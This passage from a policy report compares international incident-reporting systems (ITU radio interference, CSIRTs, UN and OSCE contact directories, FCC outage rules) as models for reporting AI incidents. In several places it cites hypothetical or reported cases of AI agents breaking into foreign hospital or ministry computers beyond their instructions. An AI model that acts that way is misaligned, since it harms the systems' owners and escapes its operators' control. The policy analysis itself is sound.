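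In July Lithuania told the Board that the interference was continuing and that Russia had not replied to its reports. In August Poland's telecoms institute recorded major disruption along the country's northern coast on 63% of days, according to *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country's North Coast* (Parsonson, 2026). The longer of Russia's two estimates ran out in September, but disruption in the region continued. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to break off its approach to Kuopio, Finland, because of GPS interference, though it still landed on time.

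Some interference is harder to trace than the cases at Narva. A moving transmitter, for example, can leave before anyone takes a second bearing. When crews near Stockholm reported strong interference on 21 and 22 November, a Danish naval officer mainly suspected Russia, while an analyst whom Katola cites blamed a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off. Sweden's transport agency declined to accuse any state without concrete evidence, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Nordic news reports.

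The procedure gave the Baltic states a common forum, produced a public finding against Russia and prompted an official explanation. But after about two years of complaints, pilots in the region still could not rely on satellite navigation.

### What AI lacks

There is no agreed register linking each AI system to a responsible state. If an American company's agent, running on a server in Ireland for a customer in Brazil, broke into a hospital's computers in Kenya, Kenya could reasonably complain to any of three governments, and each could refer it to another. Radio cases can also involve more than one state, as Starlink's do, but Iran knew which two governments to approach. Proposals to make AI agents traceable to whoever runs them could fill part of this gap, though governments would still have to agree which of them is responsible for each agent.

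Investigators of AI incidents also cannot rely on physical evidence to make up for the missing register. They can trace a radio signal to its transmitter, but an address in a server log may lead only to a rented machine, with no sign of who was using it. AI also has no equivalent of permissible interference, a measured level below which governments agree not to complain.

A more basic difference is that the radio procedure begins with a complaint from the victim, such as a listener who hears noise or a pilot who loses a signal. Article 15 requires a government that learns of a violation by one of its own stations to establish the facts and take action, but not to warn the countries affected. This gap matters little in radio, where victims usually notice the interference. In the Medicare case, though, Australia would have had nothing to report until OpenAI's email arrived. An AI version of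 the procedure would need to require the developer and its government to warn affected countries without waiting for a complaint.

Countries also depend on each other less in AI than in radio. Almost every country runs radio services that a neighbour could disrupt, but only a few are home to frontier AI developers. Most governments would therefore mainly be sending complaints to those few, which would have less to gain from strict rules even though their cooperation matters most.

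## The dispute over the ITU's role in cybersecurity and AI

Governments let the ITU manage radio interference because they broadly agree on what it is and nearly all of them suffer from it. They have never reached a similar agreement on cybersecurity. An attack on a network may involve crime, espionage or, in some countries, forbidden speech, and many governments don't want a UN agency dealing with those subjects.

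The internet also developed largely outside the ITU. Engineers write its main protocols in open bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and a non-profit called ICANN coordinates domain names. Supporters call this the multistakeholder model, because companies, engineers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. At the ITU, only governments vote. Companies and other outside members attend its highest conference, the Plenipotentiary, as observers with few chances to speak in the main meetings, according to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). The Internet Society, a non-profit, helps fund the IETF, so it has a stake in keeping the ITU out of the IETF's work.

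### What the ITU does for cybersecurity

Most of the ITU's cybersecurity work rests on Resolution 130, which governments adopted in 2002 and revised at every Plenipotentiary from 2006 to 2022. Under the latest of these revisions, *Resolution 130 (Rev. Bucharest, 2022)* (2022), the ITU's development bureau helps countries that ask for support to set up CSIRTs, write national strategies and draft laws against cyberthreats. The ITU also runs exercises called cyberdrills and publishes an index of what each country has done to protect itself. By 2022 it had adopted around 300 security-related standards.

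The framework for this work is the Global Cybersecurity Agenda, which the ITU launched in 2007. It covers legal measures, technical measures, organisational structures, capacity building and international cooperation. The ITU came closest to an operational role through its partnership with the International Multilateral Partnership Against Cyber Threats (IMPACT), based in Malaysia. IMPACT ran a Global Response Centre that was meant to gather information about threats and give member countries early warning. The partnership has since ended, and the 2022 resolution does not provide for a similar centre.

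The ITU is left with assisting countries rather than handling incidents. If criminals shut down a hospital's computers, the national CSIRT has to contain the attack and contact its counterparts abroad by itself, even if the ITU helped to set up the team and trained its staff. Resolution 130 encourages governments to share information voluntarily but does not require them to report an attack to the ITU, and no ITU office has the job of pursuing a complaint as the Radiocommunication Bureau does.

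Governments wrote into the resolution that the ITU must concentrate on technical and development work and leave out matters "related to national defence, national security, content and cybercrime", which fall under each state's sovereign rights. The Medicare breach would have been hard to fit within those limits because it involved an intelligence agency and a possible crime.

### The 2012 split in Dubai

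The most serious attempt to put security into an ITU treaty came in December 2012, when governments met in Dubai for the World Conference on International Telecommunications. They were there to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on how countries connect their networks and how operators settle payments for international traffic. Governments had last debated the treaty in 1988, before most people had heard of the internet. Delegates from 151 states attended the conference, and governments submitted 1,275 proposals, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*.

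Some of these proposals would have brought the internet directly into the treaty. Fierce Telecom reported on one for a new Article 3A on internet issues. Russia was a leading backer, and its draft would have given governments equal rights to manage the internet, including the allocation of names and addresses. The final text did not include Article 3A.

The security provisions that survived were mild. Article 6 committed states to "endeavour" to keep international networks secure and robust, and Article 7 asked them to try to limit spam. Neither required states to report incidents. In a separate resolution, the conference envisaged a larger role for the ITU in internet governance.

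On 14 December, 89 states signed. Khalil (2012) reported that the chairman, Mohamed al-Ghanim, thanked them and asked the other 55 "to think again". Some of the 55 had refused outright, while others wanted to consult at home first. The United States, Britain and Canada were among those that refused, and they objected to the provisions on security and spam as well as the resolution, according to Inside Global Tech (2012). China, Indonesia and Singapore signed, while Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* noted that Australia and India did not.

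The United States wanted the treaty to stay general and exclude the internet. In *US Ambassador Kramer's Remarks on the WCIT*, US ambassador Terry Kramer said the treaty's scope did not extend to "internet governance or content". DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reports that opponents also feared censorship. For example, filtering spam requires someone to decide which messages are unwanted, and a government with a treaty duty to filter spam could cite that duty when blocking political messages.

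BusinessTech's *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations* (2012) reported that Russia, China and much of Africa and the Middle East wanted governments to have more oversight of cyberspace. Their case had some merit. The old rules predated the commercial internet, and poor countries have the same vote as rich ones at the ITU, while influence in multistakeholder bodies often depends on having engineers to send. The American fears were also more about how governments might later use the text than about what it required. Fierce Wireless reported that even Kramer acknowledged that the possible consequences differed from the likely ones.

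According to the ITU's FAQ, states that did not join the 2012 treaty remain bound by the 1988 version, which also governs their relations with states that did join. China therefore cannot invoke the 2012 security article against the United States. The countries that declined to sign still dominated internet traffic, according to a commentary in CircleID (2012).

This history suggests that it would be hard to get governments to agree to a compulsory AI reporting system run by the ITU. In Dubai in 2012, they disagreed over a promise to try to keep networks secure. A duty to hand over details of a developer's failures would be a much larger commitment, and the United States, which led the opposition in Dubai, is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

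### What governments decided in Doha

The same argument resumed before the 2026 Plenipotentiary, which met in Doha from 9 to 27 November. In January the technology company Broadcom Europe proposed removing every reference to the Global Cybersecurity Agenda from Resolution 130 (*Proposed modifications of PP22*, 2026). The Internet Society accepted ITU help with cybersecurity skills but opposed making cybersecurity a priority theme of the ITU's strategic plan. In July the RCC (2026), a regional group of mostly post-Soviet communications administrations, discussed proposals on the risks of AI, the illegal use of digital technology, and trust and security.

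The European Union opposed a new treaty conference and any substantial revision of the 2012 text. But its agreed position, the Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), supported strengthening the ITU's capacity to help countries prevent, detect and resolve interference with satellite navigation. European governments already accepted the ITU's authority in that field.

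Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended the conference and 158 signed its Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the main priorities they agreed on. For AI, these are secure and interoperable use, international standards, and skills for developing countries. For network resilience, governments promised to cooperate on submarine cables, land networks and satellites through research, technical assistance and shared practices. They also agreed to support better emergency and disaster systems.

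Neither AI incidents nor cybersecurity appears by name in that list. A standard for secure AI might eventually include a format for incident records, but that would not be an agreement to send the records to anyone. It is also unclear what happened to the more disputed proposals. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how governments had resolved the argument over a new treaty, and only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts, which contain the adopted wording. It is therefore too early to conclude that Doha widened or narrowed the cybersecurity mandate.

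Even a favourable resolution would have had limited force, because plenipotentiary resolutions mainly direct the ITU's own work. A resolution on AI incidents could have required ITU staff to study the subject or help governments that asked, but it could not have obliged OpenAI to notify Australia of an incident.

### Should the ITU handle AI incidents?

In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Avinash Agarwal, of India's telecommunications department, and Manisha Nene, of the country's Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, suggest that the ITU's mandate to support CSIRTs should also cover AI incidents outside cybersecurity. They argue that AI incidents in telecommunications often cross borders and that a UN-backed body could help standardise reports and improve responses. The proposal is only a paragraph long and doesn't specify whether the ITU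 would just help countries build reporting systems, which is much easier to justify, or would receive reports itself.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, identified nine gaps in public AI incident databases. According to the version in the ITU's *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024* (2024), three countries accounted for 60% of the incidents in one database, AIAAIC, and the top sources for another were American or European newspapers. AI failures in countries those newspapers rarely cover could easily go unrecorded. Agarwal and Nene therefore recommended developing reporting standards through UN organisations such as the ITU and making the inclusion of developing countries a priority.

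The ITU has two advantages for that task. Almost every country is already a member, so nobody would have to spend years recruiting governments to a new organisation. Its members also include the ministries and regulators that oversee telephone networks, where some AI incidents will occur. Agarwal and Nene give the example of an AI spam filter that blocks legitimate messages. A cybersecurity rule may not cover this, because no attacker is involved and no data leaks, but a telecoms regulator would know which operator to question.

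Poorer countries would benefit most from ITU training. A country without a working CSIRT might have nobody able to check a message like OpenAI's or pass it to the right ministry. Training could help with this even if the ITU received no reports itself.

The ITU's contested mandate is a problem mainly for the more ambitious version. Resolution 130 already tells the ITU to consider how emerging technologies affect cybersecurity, so it could probably teach CSIRTs to deal with break-ins by AI agents without any new authority. Supporters can also point out that the exclusions concern how states apply law and policy on security and crime, which leaves room for a common technical format. But collecting reports about discriminatory algorithms or faulty medical advice would go well beyond cybersecurity and would worry governments that already suspect the ITU of seeking control over content.

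Critics can also fairly say that the ITU is slow. The Plenipotentiary meets every four years, so the next regular chance to revise its resolutions is in 2030. The 2012 CircleID commentary said the ITU needed better forums for these disputes within two to five years, yet in 2026 governments were still arguing about whether to reopen the treaty. Supporters can answer that technical work moves faster than diplomacy, and Resolution 130 allows some of it to begin before members approve a formal study question. Once rules exist, staff can also forward warnings without waiting for a conference, as they do with radio complaints, so daily operations need not be slow. However, governments would still have to agree on the rules first.

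Getting access to AI developers is a harder problem. The ITU's closest links are with telecoms ministries, regulators and network operators, while the logs needed to explain an agent's behaviour belong to AI companies. The ITU does bring the industry and governments together. Its AI for Good summit and a parallel forum drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries in July 2026, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). But companies can attend without committing to disclose their failures.

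Supporters could better reply by citing the radio procedure, in which the Bureau usually deals with governments, and they deal with whoever runs the transmitter. For AI, each government could likewise collect reports from its own developers and forward those that concern other countries, so the ITU would not need direct access to the companies. But the ITU would depend heavily on the American government, which could send its warnings straight to the affected country, or might prefer to use the UN's separate directory of cyber contact points. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* summarises the July 2026 meeting at which governments discussed that directory.

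The ITU could start with its existing cyberdrills. One exercise might open with an email from a foreign AI company to a public inbox, reporting that its agent has entered a ministry's server. The participants would decide who should read it, whom to tell and what to ask the company for.

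## How cyber response teams and governments warn one another

Most international warnings about cyberattacks bypass the ITU and go through two voluntary channels. Computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) contact each other directly to exchange technical details, and governments keep lists of officials whom their foreign counterparts can call when an incident is serious or might cause a dispute. The CSIRT channel is decades older and much better tested.

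### From the Morris worm to FIRST

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and it brought down large parts of the early internet. Institutions fought it mostly on their own. They duplicated each other's work and produced conflicting fixes, according to the official history of FIRST, the association that grew out of this episode. Within weeks the first CERT opened at Carnegie Mellon University, funded by the US military's research agency. William Scherlis, who helped plan it, told Communications of the ACM that it had to be a "safe focal point for collaboration", where institutions could share information they didn't want to make public.

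Others soon copied the idea. The US Department of Energy set up a team at its Livermore laboratory in California on 1 February 1989, according to the laboratory (LLNL). The new teams had different funders, duties and reporting rules, and struggled to work across languages and time zones. A second worm in October 1989 exposed these problems, and in 1990 the teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. An early FIRST membership list includes teams from the US Air Force and the British government. BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, later counted 442 members in FIRST, which has grown since. In July 2026 FIRST had 31 member teams in Mexico alone.

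FIRST's mailing lists and meetings help members find and get to know one another. Members then share warnings directly, since FIRST doesn't run a response centre. To join, a team needs existing members to sponsor it, and a sponsor normally visits to check how the team works and protects confidential information. This vetting is slow, but it happens before an emergency, so an analyst in Mexico City who gets an urgent call from a member team in Seoul already has some reason to believe the caller and speak freely.

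The same vetting leaves some countries out. Tuvalu, for example, was still preparing to set up a national team in 2026. Member teams can also be suspended for political reasons. FIRST, which is incorporated in the United States, suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it suspended all its Russian and Belarusian teams. Those teams could still read public alerts and call people they knew, but they lost access to the members' channels. An attack that started in Russia could therefore be harder to investigate, and Russian hospitals might hear later about attacks that started elsewhere.

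### Labels, formats and identifiers

A team that sends a warning cannot easily control where it goes next. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, which British officials devised in the early 2000s and FIRST now maintains, the sender marks each message with one of four labels to show how widely it may be shared.

| Label | Whom the recipient may pass it to |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's own organisation and among its clients |
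| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A stricter version of AMBER keeps the message inside the recipient's organisation. The labels have no legal force. A team that ignores one mainly risks losing its colleagues' trust and being left out of later warnings. That risk deters people who deal with each other every week, but it does little to deter a government that rarely receives warnings. AI warnings could carry the same labels unchanged, because the labels specify who may read a message, whatever its subject.

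Common formats also save time. STIX is a standard for describing threats in a form software can read, and TAXII is a standard for sending those descriptions. Many teams also use MISP, an open-source sharing platform that began in the Belgian military. When one team enters the internet address an attacker is using, other teams can load it into their own defences within minutes. These formats work well for facts such as addresses and the digital fingerprints of harmful files, but they would be less useful for explaining why an AI agent exceeded its instructions, which may take several pages of prose.

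Teams also need to know that they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has assigned unique numbers to publicly disclosed software flaws since 1999. Before then, two companies could use different names for one flaw, and a customer might think there were two. Several hundred organisations around the world now assign the numbers, but the American non-profit MITRE runs the programme and the US government pays for it.

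That dependence caused a scare on 15 April 2025, when MITRE warned the programme's board that its government contract would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract at the last moment, and the numbering continued without a break. By then, some board members had announced a foundation to end the programme's reliance on a single government. The EU opened its own vulnerability database the following month. Alternatives make a sudden collapse less damaging, but competing numbering systems could bring back the confusion that CVE ended.

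AI misbehaviour has no equally widespread numbering system, so governments that compare reports have no shared identifier for the same fault.

### What teams shared during WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry began locking the files on Windows computers and demanding payment to release them. Europol, the EU's police agency, soon estimated that it had hit more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. The worm spread through a flaw that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had found and used for spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained the NSA's tools and published them in April.

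The most useful warning came two months before the attack, on 14 March, when Microsoft released a patch with CVE numbers for the flaws it fixed. Computers that had installed the patch were protected from the worm's method of spreading. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had used the flaw the worm exploited for more than five years before telling Microsoft. The agency apparently told the company only because it feared its tools were no longer secret. Response teams could not have shortened that delay, because none of them knew about the flaw.

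Spain's government response team issued a public alert within hours of the attack's start, while the telephone company Telefónica was telling staff to switch off their computers. The same day, the American team published signs of infection that others could search for. European teams exchanged reports through the EU's new CSIRTs Network. Microsoft, unusually, released free fixes for versions of Windows it no longer supported.

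Luck did more than coordination to stop the spread. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher at a private security company, got a copy of the worm from a fellow researcher and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address that afternoon, as he often did to track infections, and this unexpectedly made new copies of the worm shut down. It was still morning on the American east coast, and the United States was only lightly affected. Infected computers kept contacting the address, so Hutchins could see where they were. He sent a list of them to the FBI and to Shadowserver, a non-profit that passes such data to national response teams and network owners.

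Hutchins needed an informal contact to get the sample and an established one to reach the victims. He didn't need a government's permission, and routing everything through foreign ministries would probably have delayed him by hours.

The warnings did not protect many of the organisations that received them. In March and April, England's health service had told its hospitals to install the repair, but the attack still disrupted about a third of its hospital trusts. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the health department had a plan for such an attack but had not tested it locally. Hospitals didn't know whom to tell, and some called the police. Many had lost their email or turned it off as a precaution, so staff shared news through WhatsApp on their own phones. Elsewhere, the worm hit petrol stations and universities in China and about 1,000 computers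 at Russia's interior ministry. Pirated copies of Windows, which often miss updates, may explain some infections in both countries.

### The UN's directory of contacts

Governments took much longer to build a channel of their own. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, traces the idea of a worldwide list of contacts to UN expert reports of 2013 and 2015. In 2022, states agreed to create the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs opened it on 9 May 2024. The directory is a confidence-building measure, a step states take to reduce the risk of misreading each other. The best-known example of such a measure is the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington.

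Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024) reported that 92 states had named contacts by the directory's launch. By mid-2025 the directory had about 120 states and 300 contacts, according to Pleil's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (2025). In July 2026 Russia put the number of states at 125, or about 65% of the UN's members. Growth has slowed sharply, and some of the missing states are among those that most need help. The Pacific island states of Nauru and Kiribati, for example, strongly support the directory but had not finished joining.

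Most states list both a diplomatic and a technical contact in the directory. Germany lists its foreign office and its national cybersecurity agency. The diplomatic contact can discuss whether an incident threatens relations between two countries, and the technical contact can examine logs. Only governments can open the directory, which is on a password-protected website, so OpenAI could not have used it to find a better address than the public inbox it chose for the Medicare report. During the negotiations, some states proposed separate contacts for private companies, but Dominioni notes that others, including China and the United States, were wary of giving outsiders such roles.

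Under the agreed procedure, an official with an enquiry calls or emails the relevant contact, gives a name and affiliation, and describes the incident in as much detail as possible. The official then asks for information, says how urgent the matter is, suggests a secure way to continue and names the agency that will handle the case. The recipient can answer at once or promise to look into it, if possible with an estimate of how long that will take. The two sides communicate through their own channels, and the directory stores none of their messages. They should keep what they exchange confidential and share it with others only by mutual consent.

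The recipient has no duty to reply, and many governments want replies to stay voluntary. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript from July 2026, Germany argued that such measures should avoid "the field of expectations, or even obligations". The radio procedure is stricter, since it at least requires an acknowledgement.

### Who answers the test calls

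Contact lists go out of date as officials change jobs. Before this directory opened, UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, studied earlier ones and advised the UN to ask for updates regularly and to test how quickly contacts respond. The disarmament office now sends a test message, or "ping", twice a year. The deadline for confirming receipt is 48 hours according to Pleil and 24 hours according to Dominioni. Between 60% and 70% of recipients replied to the two tests in 2024.

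If that rate applied to the 125 states now listed, between 75 and 88 governments would answer, fewer than half of the UN's members. This is a rough estimate, because the tests are old and the published rate may count individual contacts rather than governments. Replying to a test is also much easier than handling a real incident. The Dominican Republic told the July meeting that naming a contact is different from having one who can respond at any hour of the year. It wanted the response figures shared so that everyone could see how committed each government was.

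Russia, which says it first proposed the directory, similarly complained about "dead contacts" and wanted states to be told the test results. It also said some governments had listed people with no authority to deal with incidents. Publishing the results by country would cost almost nothing and might embarrass governments into replacing contacts who never replied.

In March 2025 the disarmament office, UNIDIR and the ITU ran the first simulated incident, which tested how contacts would cope with different time zones. Canada supported holding a second exercise in the autumn of 2026. Exercises can uncover problems that a ping misses, such as a contact who replies promptly but doesn't know which ministry should act.

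Governments still disagree about a standard form for messages. The disarmament office circulated a draft in 2025, but states ran out of time to discuss it properly. Russia considers the draft good enough for diplomats but wants more precise data for technical contacts. Thailand asked for fields on urgency and confidentiality, and Côte d'Ivoire warned against anything that would slow people down in an emergency. Singapore preferred to let states use the directory flexibly before writing more rules. Its approach seems sensible for a system with little experience of real incidents, although a short optional form would help an official who has never made such a call.

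### The forum that took over in 2026

Governments now have a permanent forum for these arguments, the UN Global Mechanism on ICT (information and communications technology) security, which held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes how it replaced the temporary groups in which governments had discussed cybersecurity since 2004. The mechanism oversees the directory, which the UN disarmament office (UNODA) still runs. The full membership will meet every year and review the mechanism every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. Two smaller groups will do the more detailed work, and UNODA has scheduled their first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

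With a permanent forum, governments no longer have to renegotiate the directory's future every few years. But the forum still works by consensus, and the dispute over who may attend continues. In Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), more than 30 organisations and experts protested at an "unprecedented number of objections" to non-governmental participants. According to Germany, the organisations shut out included Interface, the think tank that published Pleil's study of these measures. FIRST and the International Chamber of Commerce were admitted, and the Chamber pointed out that companies are often the first to spot new threats.

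### How the OSCE's network compares

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has a longer record. Its 57 participating states include the United States, Russia, Ukraine and the countries of Central Asia, so many of them are not allies. About 60% of the states had named cyber contacts in 2015, and all but one had done so by the time of Pleil's study.

The OSCE's rules are more demanding than the UN's. States must report a change of contact within 30 days. The secretariat has tested the network twice a year since 2016. Some tests are simple checks that contacts must answer within 24 hours, and others are complicated cross-border scenarios that they have 48 hours to work through. Pleil describes the overall response rate as good, though the secretariat shares the results only with governments and without naming countries. States also have nine message templates for purposes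 such as reporting an incident, asking for information and expressing concern, and they can send messages through a secure network that already connected their capitals.

Regular contact probably matters as much as the rules. The officials on the list meet every year, and the secretariat has arranged visits between countries that are not on friendly terms. Officials in the UN directory have had much less time to build such relationships, and the directory covers more than three times as many countries.

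The OSCE states also made progress without agreeing on vocabulary. They had hoped to write a common glossary of cybersecurity terms, but their political differences were too great, so they settled for publishing more than 2,000 national definitions side by side. Iran still wants the UN to work towards shared definitions. The OSCE's experience suggests that governments could start warning each other about AI incidents before they agree on exactly what counts as one, provided each explains its own terms.

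The secretariat doesn't track use, so there is little evidence of it, but a few states have described cases. Kazakhstan asked another country for information during a cyber incident. The Czech Republic warned the other states about attacks on hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. Germany has shared information on major incidents since May 2022, including a 2023 attack on a company that provides computer services to towns in North Rhine-Westphalia.

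In each of these cases, a country that was under attack or had noticed a threat contacted the others. None involved a government volunteering that something on its own territory had broken into a neighbour's computers. The Medicare breach called for that kind of message, and there is no public evidence that either directory has been used to send one.

### Too many channels for small states

The directories overlap with other arrangements. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) presents the UN directory as a tool for states that lack other means of contact, and opposes using it to replace existing channels. Vanuatu listed the channels it has to staff: the UN directory, a round-the-clock network under the UN's cybercrime convention, regional arrangements and direct links between response teams. The same few officials often run them all. Kiribati added that every message it receives takes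 time from the small team that defends its networks.

An AI incident directory would give these officials another inbox to watch. Adding AI incidents to the duties of existing contacts would take fewer resources, even if some of them would need training to understand such incidents.

In a crisis, governments seem to turn first to people they already know. Tonga said its established partners helped quickly after an attack on its health system in 2025, and it later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those responsible. The Dominican Republic said direct technical help between countries was crucial during a ransomware attack on public services in its region. It concluded that confidence-building measures are mainly preventive and don't necessarily work for responding in real time. Both governments were describing their own experience, but their accounts are consistent with what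 happened during WannaCry.

### When the caller may be the attacker

Germany told the July meeting that another state, which it did not name, kept sending it the same message through the UN directory, even after Germany's cybersecurity agency had confirmed receipt and explained which other authority could deal with the request. At the same meeting, Russia complained that some governments ignored its requests for political reasons, and said these same governments made unfounded accusations about cyberattacks. The two complaints may concern the same correspondence, but neither government said so. South Korea and the Pacific states asked everyone to use the directory in good faith.

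This quarrel stems from a disagreement about what the directory is for. Russia sees technical exchanges between specialists as an alternative to public accusations. According to the United Nations transcript of the previous day's session, Britain said that a state may decide the directory is the wrong tool if an attack is clearly part of a deliberate state-sponsored campaign. Britain also insisted that states remain free to blame one another in public.

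Britain's caution is understandable. A victim that sends its evidence to a suspected attacker reveals how it detected the intrusion, and the attacker can use this to hide better next time. In December 2017, the United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry, and a call to Pyongyang on the day of the outbreak would probably not have stopped it. But first suspicions can be wrong. Pleil notes that attackers sometimes imitate one another or hijack computers in other countries, so a government may be accused of an attack it knew nothing about. A quick, private call could then prevent a serious dispute.

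Break-ins by AI agents may suit this channel better than most cyberattacks do. A ministry that finds an American company's agent on its network could easily mistake the break-in for espionage, so the US government would have good reason to explain what had happened. The company would first have to tell the US government about the incident.

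## How US outage and cyber reporting moved from voluntary to compulsory

Governments use the UN and OSCE directories voluntarily, and nobody can compel them to answer a message, but a national government has more power over companies on its own territory. The United States has used that power to make companies report telephone outages, and since 2022 it has been trying to do the same for cyberattacks. In both fields, officials relied on voluntary reports for years before concluding that they left out too much.

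### The first outage rules

On 26 June 1991, huge telephone outages hit the east and west coasts of the United States at the same time. Failures had been getting worse since 1988, and a House of Representatives committee published *Asleep at the Switch?*, a report criticizing the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator. The next year the FCC began requiring landline companies to report any outage that affected at least 30,000 customers for at least 30 minutes.

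A company's final report had to identify the root cause and assess whether following existing industry advice would have helped. Anyone could read the reports, so companies learned from their competitors' failures. According to *New Part 4 of the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications* (2004), the FCC's proposal to extend the rules to other networks, industry groups had used the reports to write more than 700 best practices, such as keeping backup power and signalling links physically separate from the main ones. Later reports showed which of these worked. The FCC also used reports to open investigations and get companies to fix problems.

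The FCC believed the rules had made networks more reliable, but its figures are only weak evidence of this. Companies filed 219 initial reports in 1996 and 142 in 2002, a fall of 35%. But the number had also fallen to 142 in 2000 before rising to 200 in 2001, and nobody can tell from these totals how much the rules contributed to the decline.

### The voluntary trial

The 1992 rules left out mobile and satellite networks, which were still small. By 2002 the number of American mobile users had grown from about 5 million to 141 million, and many people relied on mobiles to call 911. Engineers tried to adapt the landline advice to the newer networks but had too few outage reports to check whether it worked.

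Between 1999 and 2003 the FCC repeatedly asked the industry to test voluntary reporting for these networks. Fewer than three dozen companies enrolled, and few stayed active throughout. In the last round, organisers asked 28 companies to file an outage report each month or state that they had had no outage. On average, 17.5 companies (63%) did so. Participation rose to 82% in the third quarter of 2003 and fell to 69% in the fourth.

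Even these rates make the trial look better than it was, because they leave out every company that never enrolled. Companies also left important fields blank in most of the reports. A regulator with such data cannot tell whether a month with few reports had few outages or whether companies failed to report them.

The industry still wanted a voluntary system, and its standards body, ATIS, proposed a new one. The Department of Homeland Security, created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, was willing to accept this if there was persuasive evidence of "an absolute commitment from all carriers". The FCC found no such evidence, according to the published summary of its decision, *Disruptions to Communications* (2004). It had also asked how companies would keep up voluntary reporting when the managers who had promised it moved on. FCC commissioner Michael Copps wrote in *Statement of Commissioner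 Michael J. Copps* that compulsory rules might not be the FCC's first choice, but voluntary reporting had not supplied the information it needed for homeland security.

### How the FCC decides which outages count

The FCC adopted compulsory outage reporting rules for mobile, satellite and landline networks in August 2004. The rules cover voice calls and paging. The Department of Homeland Security and representatives of several cities had asked the FCC to consider data networks too, but it left them out.

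The old threshold had two flaws. Some companies counted a large business with tens of thousands of telephone lines as one customer. The rule also exempted smaller outages however long they lasted, so in theory 29,999 customers could lose service for decades without anyone having to report it.

The new threshold uses user-minutes, which are the number of users an outage could affect multiplied by its length in minutes. A company must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and reaches at least 900,000 user-minutes. Suppose a rural exchange serving 5,000 people fails for four hours, and a fault in a city cuts off 20,000 people for 40 minutes:

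- Rural outage: 5,000 users × 240 minutes = 1,200,000 user-minutes, so the company must report it.
- City outage: 20,000 users × 40 minutes = 800,000 user-minutes, so it need not.

The old rule would have covered neither outage. Under the new threshold of 900,000 user-minutes, the rural outage, which affects 5,000 users, becomes reportable after three hours. Staff at the Kansas regulator wanted to capture more rural failures with a threshold of 150,000 user-minutes, which would have made this outage reportable after 30 minutes. The FCC thought its own figure was low enough.

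Several companies wanted to count blocked calls instead, meaning calls that people tried to make but could not. The FCC refused because a failure at three in the morning blocks few calls but may reveal a weakness that would cut off a whole city at noon. The threshold therefore captures some near misses. An AI rule could similarly count the systems an agent was able to enter as well as those it damaged, though these would be harder to count than telephone numbers.

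Some failures have their own reporting thresholds because the number of users affected is a poor measure of the danger. For example, companies must report the loss of a satellite, or of equipment that routes 911 calls, if it lasts at least 30 minutes.

### Deadlines and confidentiality

The FCC first proposed requiring a full initial report within two hours. Companies objected to the paperwork, and in its August 2004 order the FCC adopted the three-step process they had suggested.

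| Document | Deadline after discovery | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | 2 hours | Time, place, services affected, brief description and a contact |
| Initial report | 72 hours | Everything the company knows so far |
| Final report | 30 days | Root cause and contributing factors, with a formal statement that the report is accurate |

The notification takes only a few minutes to write, so it barely interrupts repairs.

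Current federal rules (*47 C.F.R. § 4.9*) require a company whose outage may affect a 911 call centre to notify the centre as well as the regulator. A report to the regulator therefore does not replace a warning to those in danger, whereas under California's SB 53 it can.

The biggest change between the proposal and the final order was that the FCC made outage reports confidential. In February 2004 it had written that its landline reporting system would probably not have succeeded without public reports. By August, Homeland Security and most of the companies that commented had persuaded it that terrorists could use the reports to find weak points, so it exempted them from routine release under freedom of information law.

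As a result, companies lost direct access to each other's reports. To make up for this, the FCC promised that its staff would analyse the reports and share the lessons without sensitive details. This arrangement protects companies but depends on the FCC having enough skilled analysts. Outsiders also find it harder to check whether a company or the FCC has missed something.

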